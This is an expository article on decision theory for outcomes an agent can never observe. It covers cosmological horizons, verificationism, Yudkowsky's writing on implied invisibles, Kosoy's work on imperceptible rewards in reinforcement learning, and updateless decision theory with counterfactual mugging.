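# Decision theory for consequences that an agent cannot observe

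## Outcomes beyond observation, and how a choice is evaluated

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, or anything else that can deliberate and act) should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. In most textbook cases, the agent soon finds out. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home knows by the end of the walk whether they got wet. But some choices have results that the agent can never learn. A dying man writing his will can leave his savings to a cousin or to a village school that is short of money. The savings might keep the school open for another generation, or they might arrive too late and go to its creditors. He will be dead before either happens, but he cares which it will be, and he has to decide now.

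People don't generally find wills paradoxical, but the literature on unobservable outcomes mostly concerns stranger cases with the same structure. Some come from cosmology, because the expansion of the universe puts distant events permanently out of contact. Others come from work that began on the forum LessWrong in 2009, when the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a decision theory in which an agent takes account of possibilities it already knows did not happen.

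### Unobserved and unobservable

An unobservable outcome is a consequence of a choice that the agent could not confirm or refute by any observation, now or later. If the dying man never opens the school's accounts, their contents are unobserved but still observable, because he could look. What happens to the school after his death is unobservable to him. The definition is relative to an agent, since his executor may well see the school thrive or close.

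Astronomers have also had to decide carefully what counts as unobservable. *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology* starts with the limit of present-day telescopes, which is only technological. Nobody would call a galaxy unscientific because the telescope needed to see it hasn't been built yet. Even a perfect telescope could not see past the particle horizon, the distance from which light has had time to reach us since the beginning of the universe. But if the expansion were slowing down, our remote descendants would see galaxies that lie beyond that horizon today, and the paper suggests that waiting billions of years to see a galaxy differs from waiting decades only in length.

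The event horizon is a harder limit. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), a chapter in an encyclopedia of astrophysics, defines it as the distance that light can travel from now until the end of the universe. We will never see anything that happens today beyond that distance. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image, have crossed it. We see them by light they gave off long ago, but we will never see them as they are today. So observability applies to individual events rather than to whole galaxies.

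The word "never" depends on a cosmological model, because an event horizon exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The chapter mentions recent hints that dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, may change over time.

### Three kinds of unobservable outcome

With the will, the agent starts something and then loses causal contact with it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, gives the physical example of a photon sent into the void between superclusters, which after some time can no longer interact with the sender even in principle. The same could happen to a shipload of colonists.

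Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, distinguishes the region that we can affect from several regions that we can observe, now or eventually. A short calculation shows how much of the region we can affect is too far away for a reply to reach Earth. Let D be the greatest distance that light leaving Earth today can ever cover, measured in present-day distances; on the standard model it is about 16 billion light-years. A signal to a point at distance d and the reply must each cover d, so the reply can arrive only if 2d is less than D. Light sent today can therefore reach a ball of radius D, but replies can return only from a ball of half that radius, which has one eighth of the volume. (This assumes flat space and constant dark energy.) In the other seven eighths, an act on Earth can have effects that nobody who stays on Earth will ever hear about.

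Other unobservable outcomes lie outside the agent's own history, in possibilities that its evidence has ruled out or in the lives of copies elsewhere. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) discusses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a coin has landed heads and a predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it expected the agent to hand over the $100 on heads. The agent who sees heads knows that the payment on tails will not happen. A copy is a simpler case. If a distant duplicate runs the same decision procedure on the same memories, it will choose as the original does, and the original will never see the result. In both cases, the agent's way of deciding has results, or would have had them, somewhere the agent is not.

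The last category is supposed facts that would make no difference to anyone's experience. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) considers the view that all possible worlds exist but some are more real than others, with each having some amount of "reality fluid", also called measure. If two worlds had identical histories but one was twice as real as the other, their inhabitants would see, feel and remember exactly the same things, and no one else could tell the worlds apart either. An agent's acts do not obviously change how real a world is, so a world's measure is hardly a consequence in the ordinary sense. It could still matter to a choice, such as which of the two worlds to help.

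### The parts of the calculation

A world, in the sense that the rest of the subject relies on, is one complete way things might be, with its whole history. An act is one of the things that the agent can do. A utility function gives each world a number for how good its history is by the agent's lights, and the prior gives each world a weight before the agent takes any observation into account. The weights sum to 1. The expected utility of an act *a* is then a sum over worlds *w* of weight times utility:

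EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

P(*w*) is the weight of the world, and U(*a*, *w*) is the utility of the way its history goes if the agent does *a*. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the largest sum. (If the act is itself evidence about which world is actual, causal and evidential decision theorists disagree over the right weights. Nothing of the kind happens in the will.)

In the dying man's case, we can group all the worlds into those where his savings would rescue the school and those where they would come too late. Suppose he gives these two groups weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and has the following utilities.

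| | Savings would rescue the school (0.4) | Savings would come too late (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them to the school | 10 | 0 |
| Leave them to the cousin | 5 | 5 |

The school gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The cousin gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5, so he should leave the money to the cousin.

These figures come from a more ordinary example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in which a walker thinks that rain has a probability of 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Unlike the dying man, the walker finds out how the choice turned out, but neither sum includes a term for that difference.

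The usual way of assigning utilities does not require the agent to observe the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The agent considers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and judges what chance of the best would make the gamble exactly as attractive as the intermediate outcome. The cousin's inheritance has utility 5, halfway between 0 and 10, because the man is indifferent between a certain inheritance for the cousin and a fair coin toss between a rescued school and wasted savings. He can make that judgement without learning which outcome occurs. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, so multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no recommendation.

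### Where observation enters

Observation enters through the weights. Suppose that the man sends for the school's accounts, which will show either small debts or large ones. If the savings would rescue the school, there is a 0.9 chance that the accounts show small debts; if the savings would come too late, the chance is 0.3. Two worlds now become four:

- rescue possible, small debts: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
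- rescue possible, large debts: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- too late, small debts: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- too late, large debts: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The accounts arrive and show small debts. To update, the man removes the worlds that conflict with this observation and rescales the remaining weights so that they again sum to 1. Removing the two worlds with large debts leaves a total weight of 0.54, so the weight of the world in which a rescue is possible rises to 0.36 / 0.54, or two thirds. The utilities are still 10, 0 and 5, so leaving the savings to the school now has an expected utility of about 6.7, compared with 5 for leaving them to the cousin, and the man should change his mind.

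He could also have decided before the accounts came by choosing a policy, which is a rule that fixes an act for every observation he might make. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the theory of that name as one on which the best agent is the one with the best policy, judged by its prior. The man has four policies. By the original weights, always choosing the school is worth 4 and always choosing the cousin is worth 5. Choosing the school if the debts are small and the cousin if they are large is worth 0.36 × 10 + 0.46 × 5 = 5.9, and the reverse rule is worth 3.1. So if he follows the best policy, he does just what he would do after updating.

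That agreement arises because, when the man reads accounts that show small debts, nothing in the worlds with large debts depends on what he does next, so he can safely drop them. In counterfactual mugging, the agent can't safely drop the tails world, because the payment there depends on what the agent would do on heads. Updating sets the weight of the tails world to zero, so the $10,000 adds nothing to the evaluation, however much the agent values the money. Wei Dai's proposal leaves out this update.

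Updating affects the three kinds of unobservable outcome differently. For events that pass out of reach, evidence can still shift the weights beforehand, as the accounts did, but nothing will ever settle the matter. Possibilities that the evidence has ruled out lose all their weight. When two hypotheses differ only in facts that make no difference to experience, observation cannot change their relative weights. Both give every possible observation the same probability, so each new observation rescales their weights by the same factor, and a prior ratio of three to one stays three to one.

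In such cases everything depends on the prior. A common proposal is a simplicity prior, which gives a world more weight the shorter the computer program that would produce it. Yudkowsky stresses that the weight depends on the length of the code, not the size of the world, so billions of extra galaxies that obey the same laws do not reduce that weight. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) gives the example of a special clause that stops the sun from rising after 1 June 2026, which makes the program longer and so lowers the world's weight.

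### Where observation does not enter

The formula allows utility to depend only on what the agent experiences, but does not require it. If the dying man had a utility function of that kind, he would rate all four cells of his table alike, at least if his last days went the same way whatever he signed, and he would have no reason to prefer either option. But preferences need not be selfish, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a parent can prefer giving up his own life to letting his child die. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, illustrated the difference between the two kinds of utility function by imagining a machine that gives its user any experience, such as that of writing a great novel, while the user floats in a tank. Anyone whose utility depends only on experience should have no objection to the tank as such.

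Writers on unobservable outcomes usually define utility on whole worlds. Wei Dai, for example, treats each candidate universe as a program, and the utility function ranks complete histories of how the programs run, even if the agent never receives a signal from the part it cares about. Matolcsi's standard prize is a happy planet that comes into being far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. An agent can rank the world with the planet above the world without it, and the formula applies to that preference just as it does to a preference for staying dry.

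The formula permits a utility function that covers unobservable outcomes, but it leaves open why an agent should count them. The weights also need another source wherever observation cannot correct them. One possible source is a simplicity prior, which depends on the programming language used to measure each program's simplicity.

The third question is whether the weights can be correct or incorrect. On the standard interpretation, the weights represent the agent's beliefs and the utilities represent its desires, so 0.4 is how confident the man is that his money would rescue the school. But a weight affects a choice only after it is multiplied by a utility. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* raises the possibility that the weight instead measures how much the agent cares about a world. If that is right, two people could give different weights to the same worlds without either being mistaken.

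## Why an outcome nobody will observe can matter to a choice

An agent could have two reasons for leaving an unobservable outcome out of the sum. The first is that a claim about something nobody will ever observe may be meaningless, leaving nothing to weight. The second is that the claim may be meaningful, but its truth can't matter to a person it will never affect. Yudkowsky's essay on the photon mainly addresses the first reason, though its last example also bears on the second.

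### The photon and the colony ship

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky asks whether the sender should think that the photon stops existing once it has passed permanently out of reach. He finds the idea silly, and his reasons amount to a short argument:

1. Experiments that people can carry out strongly support certain general laws, including the conservation of energy.
2. These laws make no exception for particles that have left somebody's reach.
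3. The sender has ordinary evidence, such as a memory of pressing the button, that the photon set out.
4. The laws and the launch together imply that the photon goes on existing.
5. Anyone who believes the laws and the launch should be at least as confident of what they jointly imply.

The last step is a theorem of probability. L stands for the laws, E for the launch and C for the claim that the photon still exists. If L and E together imply C, then P(C | E) ≥ P(L | E), where the bar means "given". A physicist who knows that the photon was launched, and is 99% sure of the laws, has to be at least 99% sure that the photon still exists.

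Yudkowsky first said only that the photon probably goes on existing because that is the simpler story. He then decided that this wasn't quite right, and a commenter on the original post explained the difference. Solomonoff induction, the formal method Yudkowsky has in mind for ranking hypotheses by simplicity, gives probabilities to general laws rather than to claims about photons. People then use the laws to work out what happens to a photon.

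Keeping the two steps apart limits what one may believe. Yudkowsky calls the departed photon an "implied invisible". If the sender believed without reason that the photon had hit a speck of dust in the void, the speck would be an "additional invisible", because neither the laws nor the evidence implies it. Yudkowsky would leave such a claim at its prior probability, and he doubts that it is worth tracking.

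The first premise depends on a prior preference for simplicity. Every test of energy conservation took place where somebody could observe the result. A rival set of laws, identical except that it deletes whatever crosses the horizon, would have passed all the same tests and will pass all future ones. The simplicity prior favours the ordinary laws because the extra clause about deletion makes the rival somewhat less probable. One early reader objected that Yudkowsky couldn't cite conservation of energy against vanishing photons, since the law rests on the cases that people have examined. That objection would be fair without the simplicity prior.

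Little is at stake in what happens to a photon, so Yudkowsky gives an example with people instead. A ship leaves for a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time the passengers arrive and establish a colony, the expansion of the universe will have carried them too far away to send a message back. Yudkowsky asks whether the colony is worth the effort for the sake of the people who will live happily there.

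If launching the ship lowers utility by 20 and a thriving colony adds 100, the expected utility of launching is 100*p* − 20, where *p* is the probability that the ship survives the crossing and founds such a colony. The launchers should go ahead if *p* is above 0.2. Someone who trusts the laws of physics and the ship might put *p* at 0.9, which gives an expected utility of 70. Someone who thinks that ships cease to exist at the horizon puts *p* at 0, which gives −20. These two people disagree about whether to build the ship, even though they expect to see exactly the same things for the rest of their lives.

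### Whether the claim says anything

A more radical opponent would refuse to put any number on *p* because they consider "the colony is thriving" meaningless. The logical positivists officially held this view about statements that no observation could test. The encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle* traces the first explicit formulation of their principle to Friedrich Waismann in 1930.

Ayer's version, in *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1952), is that a sentence has factual meaning for a person only if they know what observations would lead them to accept or reject it. If the sentence and its denial both fit any future experience they might have, it is a tautology or a "mere pseudo-proposition" for them. His example is the philosopher F. H. Bradley's remark that "the Absolute" enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of them. Nobody can think of an observation that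 would count for or against this remark.

Read literally, the rule makes claims about the colony's fate meaningless, because whatever the launchers see from now on will fit both a thriving colony and a dead one. But Ayer also accepts sentences that can be verified only in principle. When he wrote, no rocket could take anyone to the far side of the Moon, yet he counted "there are mountains on the farther side of the moon" as meaningful because he knew what he would see if he got there. The launchers know equally well what they would see if they were aboard the ship. It is not obvious which part of Ayer's account should take priority.

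Other positivists were more lenient. Moritz Schlick, who founded the Vienna Circle, argued in 1936 that verification need only be logically possible, according to a summary in *Logical Positivism*, so it doesn't matter to him whether anyone could build the spaceship. Carnap's *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* discusses the case closest to the photon's, a statement that past experience supported but that nobody can test any longer. He allows that people place less confidence in such a statement, but he considers it just as meaningful as one that can be tested at any time.

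The best-known critics of untestable statements would probably have accepted statements about the colony. One of Yudkowsky's own readers took a stricter view, holding that existence is a relation between things that can interact, so the photon ceases to exist relative to its sender, and whether it exists relative to anything else is irrelevant.

The positivists also never found a rule that separated meaningful sentences from meaningless ones in the way they wanted. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, reviews the attempts. If a sentence is meaningful only when observations could conclusively prove it, then "arsenic is poisonous" is meaningless, because it covers infinitely many cases. All general laws would be meaningless too, which would rule out most of science and the first premise of the photon argument.

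Ayer therefore proposed a weaker test, which a sentence passes if adding it to other premises implies an observation sentence that those premises don't imply alone. Isaiah Berlin noticed that every sentence passes this test. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" can be combined with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red". Together they imply "this is red", which the added premise doesn't imply alone.

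In his second edition, Ayer restricted the helping premises to ones that were analytic (true by meaning alone) or could pass a test of their own. The logician Alonzo Church got round that too. Take three observation sentences *p*, *q* and *r*, none of which implies another, and any sentence *s*, however nonsensical. Now build the compound "either not-*p* and *q*, or *r* and not-*s*". Adding *p* knocks out the first half and leaves *r*, which *p* alone doesn't imply, so the compound passes the test and may serve as a helper. Adding *s* to the compound knocks out the second half and leaves *q*, so *s* passes as well. (If the compound implied *q* unaided, then "*r* and not-*s*" would imply *q*. In that case not-*s* would pass, and its negation *s* with it.)

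### Tracing the causes

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), four years after the photon example. He wanted a rule that excludes meaningless statements without excluding any that might be true. He thinks the rule can't require a statement to make a difference to what someone experiences. Suppose someone says that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake. No experience will ever bear on this claim. Yet the particles could have been in that arrangement, and they weren't, so he counts the claim as false, not meaningless.

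His replacement rule treats a universe as a connected fabric of causes and effects. A statement can be true or false of that universe only if it concerns something the speaker could locate by following causal links, in either direction, from themselves. The launchers saw the shipyard, the shipyard produced the ship, and the ship went over the horizon. They know the last link holds because they have watched objects persist many times before. By contrast, Yudkowsky imagines people who call writers "post-utopian" for showing "colonial alienation" and explain "colonial alienation" by "post-utopian", so that neither term connects to anything else.

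Yudkowsky's *Causal Reference* (2012) distinguishes this rule from the sensory test with a case that the rule excludes. A programmer simulates our universe and adds two hidden variables. Whenever a certain man sneezes, one variable goes to the first of its two values and the other goes to the second. Neither variable ever affects anything in the simulation. One day the man wonders whether there is a variable that goes to 1 when he sneezes. He feels that he has asked a real question, but nothing makes his thought refer to one variable rather than the other, or connects his "1" with either value.

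Neither the hidden variables nor the departed ship sends anything back. A reader pointed out that any moment in time divides the universe in the same way, since the past affects the future but not the reverse. Yudkowsky replied, in the comments on *Causal Reference*, that people pick out what they are talking about by generalising over a type of link that repeats. People constantly see objects continue to exist from one moment to the next, and the ship's crossing is another instance of this, but the man has never seen a sneeze set a hidden variable.

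The rule covers only whether a claim can be true, so we still have to decide whether to believe it. The claims about the cake and the colony both satisfy the rule, but the first is extremely improbable, while the second is reasonable to believe given the laws.

Several readers straight away noticed a weakness in Yudkowsky's theory, which makes causation the test of what is real. He explains causation through probabilities, and he treats probabilities as degrees of belief. If causation is part of how a limited observer organises the world, it is an odd test of what is real. One reader argued that an all-knowing being would have no use for causation, because it would already know what was going to happen. Yudkowsky said that he couldn't recall seeing the theory in academic work, so it had no history of criticism there.

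The causal rule hardly matters for the ship, since Carnap and Schlick would reach the same conclusion without it. It matters more in stranger cases. Anyone who applies the rule strictly will have trouble with a possible world that has no causal connection with ours. They will also have trouble with two identical worlds of which one has more reality fluid, because nothing specifies what the supposed difference between them is.

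### A belief that predicts nothing new

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought that even if the sentence about the colony meant something, believing it was a waste of effort. One said he would expect all the same experiences as Yudkowsky if he took the universe to end at the limits of what could affect him or be affected by him, so he couldn't see what there was to argue about. Another said that believing in a daughter who had left for good gave him no predictive power, and that she was equally abstract to him whether alive or dead.

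Once a ship has passed beyond a horizon from which no signal can return, beliefs about what happens to its passengers don't help anyone left behind predict what they will observe. But those beliefs can still affect decisions made before the crossing. Suppose engineers can fit a second life-support unit that will switch on only when the ship is past the horizon. Leaving it out may kill the passengers if they go on existing, but the unit is useless if they vanish. The engineers have to decide whether to install it, even though they will never learn what happened.

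A third reader's rule of thumb was to ignore any model of reality under which all actions are equally good, because it can't affect a decision. By that rule, the photon stops mattering to a choice as soon as it leaves, but the belief about the passengers matters as long as something can still be done for them.

The sceptic can object that the belief affects the engineers' choice only because they already care what happens to people they will never hear from. An engineer who didn't care could hold the same belief about the passengers and still leave the unit out. So the reply about action depends on whether a utility function can reasonably cover outcomes the agent will never observe.

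### Whether value stops at experience

Suppose someone offers the launchers a cheaper product. For 2 units instead of 20, they can have a film of a launch and a false memory of having paid for a real launch, and they will believe until they die that a colony is doing well somewhere. Hearing nothing from the colony will not contradict this belief, because a real colony could not send them messages either.

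If their utility depends only on their own experience, the fake is the better purchase because it gives the same satisfaction for 18 units less. But if it depends on how the world goes, they spend 2 units on the fake and get no benefit. Nozick's experience machine presents the same choice for a whole life. He expected people to refuse the machine because they want to do things such as write a novel, not just feel that they have done them.

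His critics reply that the refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may refuse out of distrust of the machine or attachment to the life they know. Someone who learned today that they had already spent forty years in the tank might well choose to stay.

A case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) seems to count against the idea that an unobserved outcome can matter. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, but they part and he forgets the meeting. Much later the stranger is cured, and Parfit never learns of it. He finds it implausible that the cure makes his own life go better.

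That is a good reason to think that a person's *well-being* has to involve their own life in some way, but it is not a reason to ignore the stranger. If Parfit could have paid for the treatment when they met, the prospect of a cure would have been a reason to pay, even though he would never learn whether it worked and would be no better off if it did.

The view that only experience has value also comes in two easily confused versions. A traditional utilitarian hedonist counts pleasure and suffering in anybody's life. The colonists will have pleasures and sufferings, so this hedonist has as much reason to launch as anyone. Only the second version, which counts just the agent's own experiences, makes the colony irrelevant to the choice.

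The narrow version does have two advantages. An agent that cares only about what it will experience finds out when it has chosen badly, and nobody can manipulate it with stories about places it can't check. Yudkowsky admits that his own rule is vulnerable to such stories in theory. He imagines invisible demons that will torture an astronomically large number of victims, permanently out of sight, if you ever say the word "Niblick". Even if the victims are very unlikely to exist, there can be so many of them that the expected harm is still huge. He says he can't think of a case where the rule fails in human practice.

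No argument from physics can refute someone who cares only about their own experience. They can accept that the colonists will exist and remain indifferent to them. It is unclear how many people still hold this view after considering a specific case. One commenter on the photon essay had claimed that no sane utility function would value things that nobody could measure even in principle, but he withdrew the claim after reading the colony ship example.

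### When the reward never shows up

Caring about unobservable outcomes has a drawback, and the clearest account of it comes from the mathematics of learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Normally it sees the reward every round. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) asks what happens when it doesn't. In her example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, but she usually won't see the result.

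She starts from a standard model in which the world is always in some hidden state. Each act moves the world to a new state and produces an observation, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the act. The reward is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the hidden state, and the observation may not reveal it.

Before losing contact with the colony ship, Earth can send one last command directing its spare power to either the greenhouse or the library. The ship acknowledges either command with the same tone, and Earth hears nothing after that. A designer might have had one of the following two reward functions in mind.

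| Command | What Earth observes | Reward if food matters | Reward if books matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to the greenhouse | tone, then silence | 1 | 0 |
| Power to the library | tone, then silence | 0 | 1 |

An agent using the first function would choose the greenhouse, and an agent using the second would choose the library. Either agent could send commands to a thousand such ships and never receive a signal that fits one function better than the other. An agent can't learn its goal from this feedback, so somebody has to tell it which function to use.

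Kosoy's example shows that telling the agent what matters may not be enough. Suppose the agent knows that food matters, but the labels have come off the switch. On one hypothesis "up" feeds the greenhouse, and on the other "down" does. The agent's observations are the same regardless, so it will never learn which hypothesis is true. Yet the best act under one hypothesis is the worst under the other.

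The agent can still choose. If its prior gives 0.7 to the first hypothesis, "up" has an expected reward of 0.7 and "down" has 0.3. Kosoy points out that, in general, each hidden reward can be replaced by its expected value given what the agent has observed, without changing any policy's expected utility. Hidden rewards therefore pose no special problem for an agent that just wants the best option by its prior.

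The agent never improves. Researchers measure learning by regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what it would have earned if it had known the true environment from the start. If the switch game repeats with a starting reward of one half, even odds on the two hypotheses, and a discount factor of 0.9, so that each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent's expected total is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that knew the wiring would get 0.5 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.5. As the discount factor approaches 1, giving later rounds more weight, the agent's average loss per round approaches one half, whereas that of an agent that learns would approach zero.

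Kosoy solves this by restricting what rewards can depend on. She requires two hidden states to have the same reward if they give the same probabilities of observations for every way the agent could act. She also requires a random mixture of two states to have the corresponding average of their rewards. She then proves that for any continuous reward of this kind, there is an experiment that is sure to end, and a way to score its results so that the score on average equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

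Observing an outcome may ruin it. Kosoy imagines Clippy, an AI that wants paperclips, working levers that shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Clippy can open a shutter to look inside, but this sets the machinery moving and ruins the metal. To have paperclips, Clippy must keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it doesn't see them.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) questions the usual assumption that an agent can always observe its rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example with coins whose value the agent sees only if it first pushes a button, and it loses reward while pushing it. The coins count whether or not anyone sees their value. The agent needs the button to find out which coin is large, but once it knows, it should ignore the button and take that coin.

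Kosoy's main theorem gives a performance guarantee for a simplified setting in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know its reward. In her example, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by colour but doesn't know which is heavier until it weighs some. The designers must supply the reward function, a procedure for estimating the reward and a way of scoring the results, and the robot works out the rest. The guarantee requires an estimation procedure that finishes within a bounded expected time and an environment without traps, meaning mistakes from which the agent can never recover. The average regret then shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient, at least roughly as fast as the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor.

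This guarantee does not cover the colony. Once the ship is over the horizon, no experiment on Earth can distinguish a thriving colony from a dead one, so Kosoy's restricted rewards must be the same for both. Alice's donation is different because somebody could check on the people she helped.

The agent's own death raises the same problem. Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that could stop a bullet with its own body. If every state after its destruction yields the same blank observation, they must all get the same reward, and the robot can't prefer a death that saves its client to one that doesn't. Under the same rule, the dying man from the earlier example couldn't prefer a rescued school to a bankrupt one.

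Kosoy says that unobservable rewards can be allowed again if we give up on learnability and ask only that the agent do what is best according to its prior, as the dying man did. She considers this standard too weak because it guarantees nothing about any specific environment, and too strong because finding the best policy takes more computation than anyone can do.

She also sketches a way to keep some of the guarantee by having the agent take advice from someone who already knows where the traps are. The states after the agent's death could then have any rewards, because the agent would rely on the advisor to judge when to risk itself. She thinks one could plausibly prove a regret bound for such an agent, but leaves the proof to future work.

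## Choosing a policy without updating on what one sees

If the dying man had seen the school's accounts, he would have made the same choice whether he updated on them or followed the policy that was best according to his prior. Updateless decision theory (UDT) matters when these two methods lead to different choices, as in counterfactual mugging.

### Worlds as programs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has source code S and receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output Y, its decision. The question is what S should be, so "run S" is not a useful answer.

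Wei Dai begins with consequences inside computations. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y rather than some other output, which may change the rest of the program's run. He then treats the physical universe as a program that contains S as a subroutine. Such a program is called a world program, and its execution history is the complete record of how it runs.

The agent doesn't know which program its universe corresponds to, so its designer gives it a list of programs to care about. The designer also gives it a utility function on lists of execution histories, with one history for each program. If the agent's preferences about one program never depend on what happens in another, those preferences can be expressed as a weight for each program and a utility for each way it could run.

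The agent also needs to predict how the programs would run if it returned Y. It can't trace them all to the end, so Wei Dai assumes a subroutine called "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities, and he leaves open how it would work. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the resulting rule as a formula:

EU(*Y*, given input *X*) = Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*)

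The sum runs over all lists *E* of execution histories. M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the algorithm returned *Y* on input *X*, and U(*E*) is the utility of their running that way. The algorithm returns the output with the largest sum.

The agent never uses X to rule out programs. Some programs may neither call S with X nor depend on what S would return if they did. These programs add the same amount to the value of every output, so the agent can ignore them without setting their weights to zero.

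An agent of this kind can still learn from experience, as Wei Dai shows with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, which is highest on average when the stated probabilities match the frequencies. After one red ball, an ordinary Bayesian rules out every order of draws that begins with white and answers 4/9, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. The updateless agent keeps all the orders and chooses its answer for the input "one red ball so far". That input occurs only in orders that begin with red, and the next ball is red in 4/9 of those, so the agent's best answer is also 4/9.

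### Choosing every response at once

Under the 2009 rule, now called UDT 1.0, an agent chooses an output for one input at a time. Six months later, Wei Dai found that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In a simple example from LessWrong, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

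Suppose the agent sees heads, and its mathematical intuition assigns probability *q* to its counterpart choosing $10, whatever the agent itself chooses. Choosing $10 is then worth 10*q*, and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*). If *q* is above two thirds, the agent chooses $10. Its counterpart reasons the same way, so the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20.

The agent could handle this example by expecting its counterpart to answer as it does, but that doesn't help in the one Wei Dai used in 2010. Two copies of an agent receive different inputs, "1" and "2", and each has to output A or B. Each gets $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. A copy has no reason to prefer either output, whether it expects the other to choose as it does or treats the other's choice as a coin toss. If both copies break ties alphabetically, they both output A and get nothing.

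The corrected theory, UDT 1.1, has the agent compare whole mappings from inputs to outputs before it looks at its input.

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total received |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

The second and third rows tie, but both copies do the same calculation, so an alphabetical tie-break now leads them to the same row. The copy that receives "1" outputs A, and the copy that receives "2" outputs B. McAllister's formula becomes shorter:

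EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *f* is a complete mapping, or policy, like the four rules that the dying man compared before the accounts came. The agent uses its actual input only to look up its action in the best policy. In the coin example, it compares four policies, finds that choosing $20 on either side is best, and gets $20.

UDT 1.0 could win the game with A and B if its designer gave it a suitable mathematical intuition module. The module might, for example, assign probability 1 to the agent outputting B on "2" if it outputs A on "1". But this amounts to the designer solving the game for the agent. The module should be a general method for estimating how programs run, which the designer doesn't adjust for each game.

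### Paying for a prize that does not exist

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) described the puzzle some months before Wei Dai proposed UDT. In Nesov's version, a perfectly honest predictor called Omega appears only after a coin toss and tells you that the coin landed tails. Omega asks for $100 on tails, and on heads it gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid on tails. Wei Dai's version swaps heads and tails.

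| | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Value by the prior | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin toss, the expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. An agent that updates on seeing tails counts only the $100 loss and refuses.

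Paying can be the better policy even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. Let *r* be the probability that Omega predicts correctly, whatever the agent's policy. Paying is then worth 5,000*r* − 50, and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*), because Omega will sometimes mistake a refuser for a payer. Paying is better whenever *r* is above 0.505.

The payer would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, and she knows that it didn't. She has to accept more than the people who launched the colony ship did. They will never hear from the colony but can believe that it exists, whereas she is certain that nobody ever received the money.

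Nesov rules out the easy ways she could actually benefit from paying. She will never see Omega again, so she can't be building a reputation. She heard of the deal only after the toss, so she couldn't have signed a contract to pay. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. If quantum mechanics gives rise to many branching worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so she can't be paying to benefit richer counterparts in other branches.

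One of Nesov's readers proposed a version of the puzzle in which a prize company comes to your house with its last two lottery tickets, one of which is worth $10,000. You're out, so your friend Bob spends $100 of his own money on a ticket for you, and it loses. Another reader thought you should pay him back, since the ticket was worth an expected $5,000 when Bob bought it. But you will see Bob again, and you probably want him to do the same kind of thing next time, so it's hard to tell how much of the intuition depends on the friendship.

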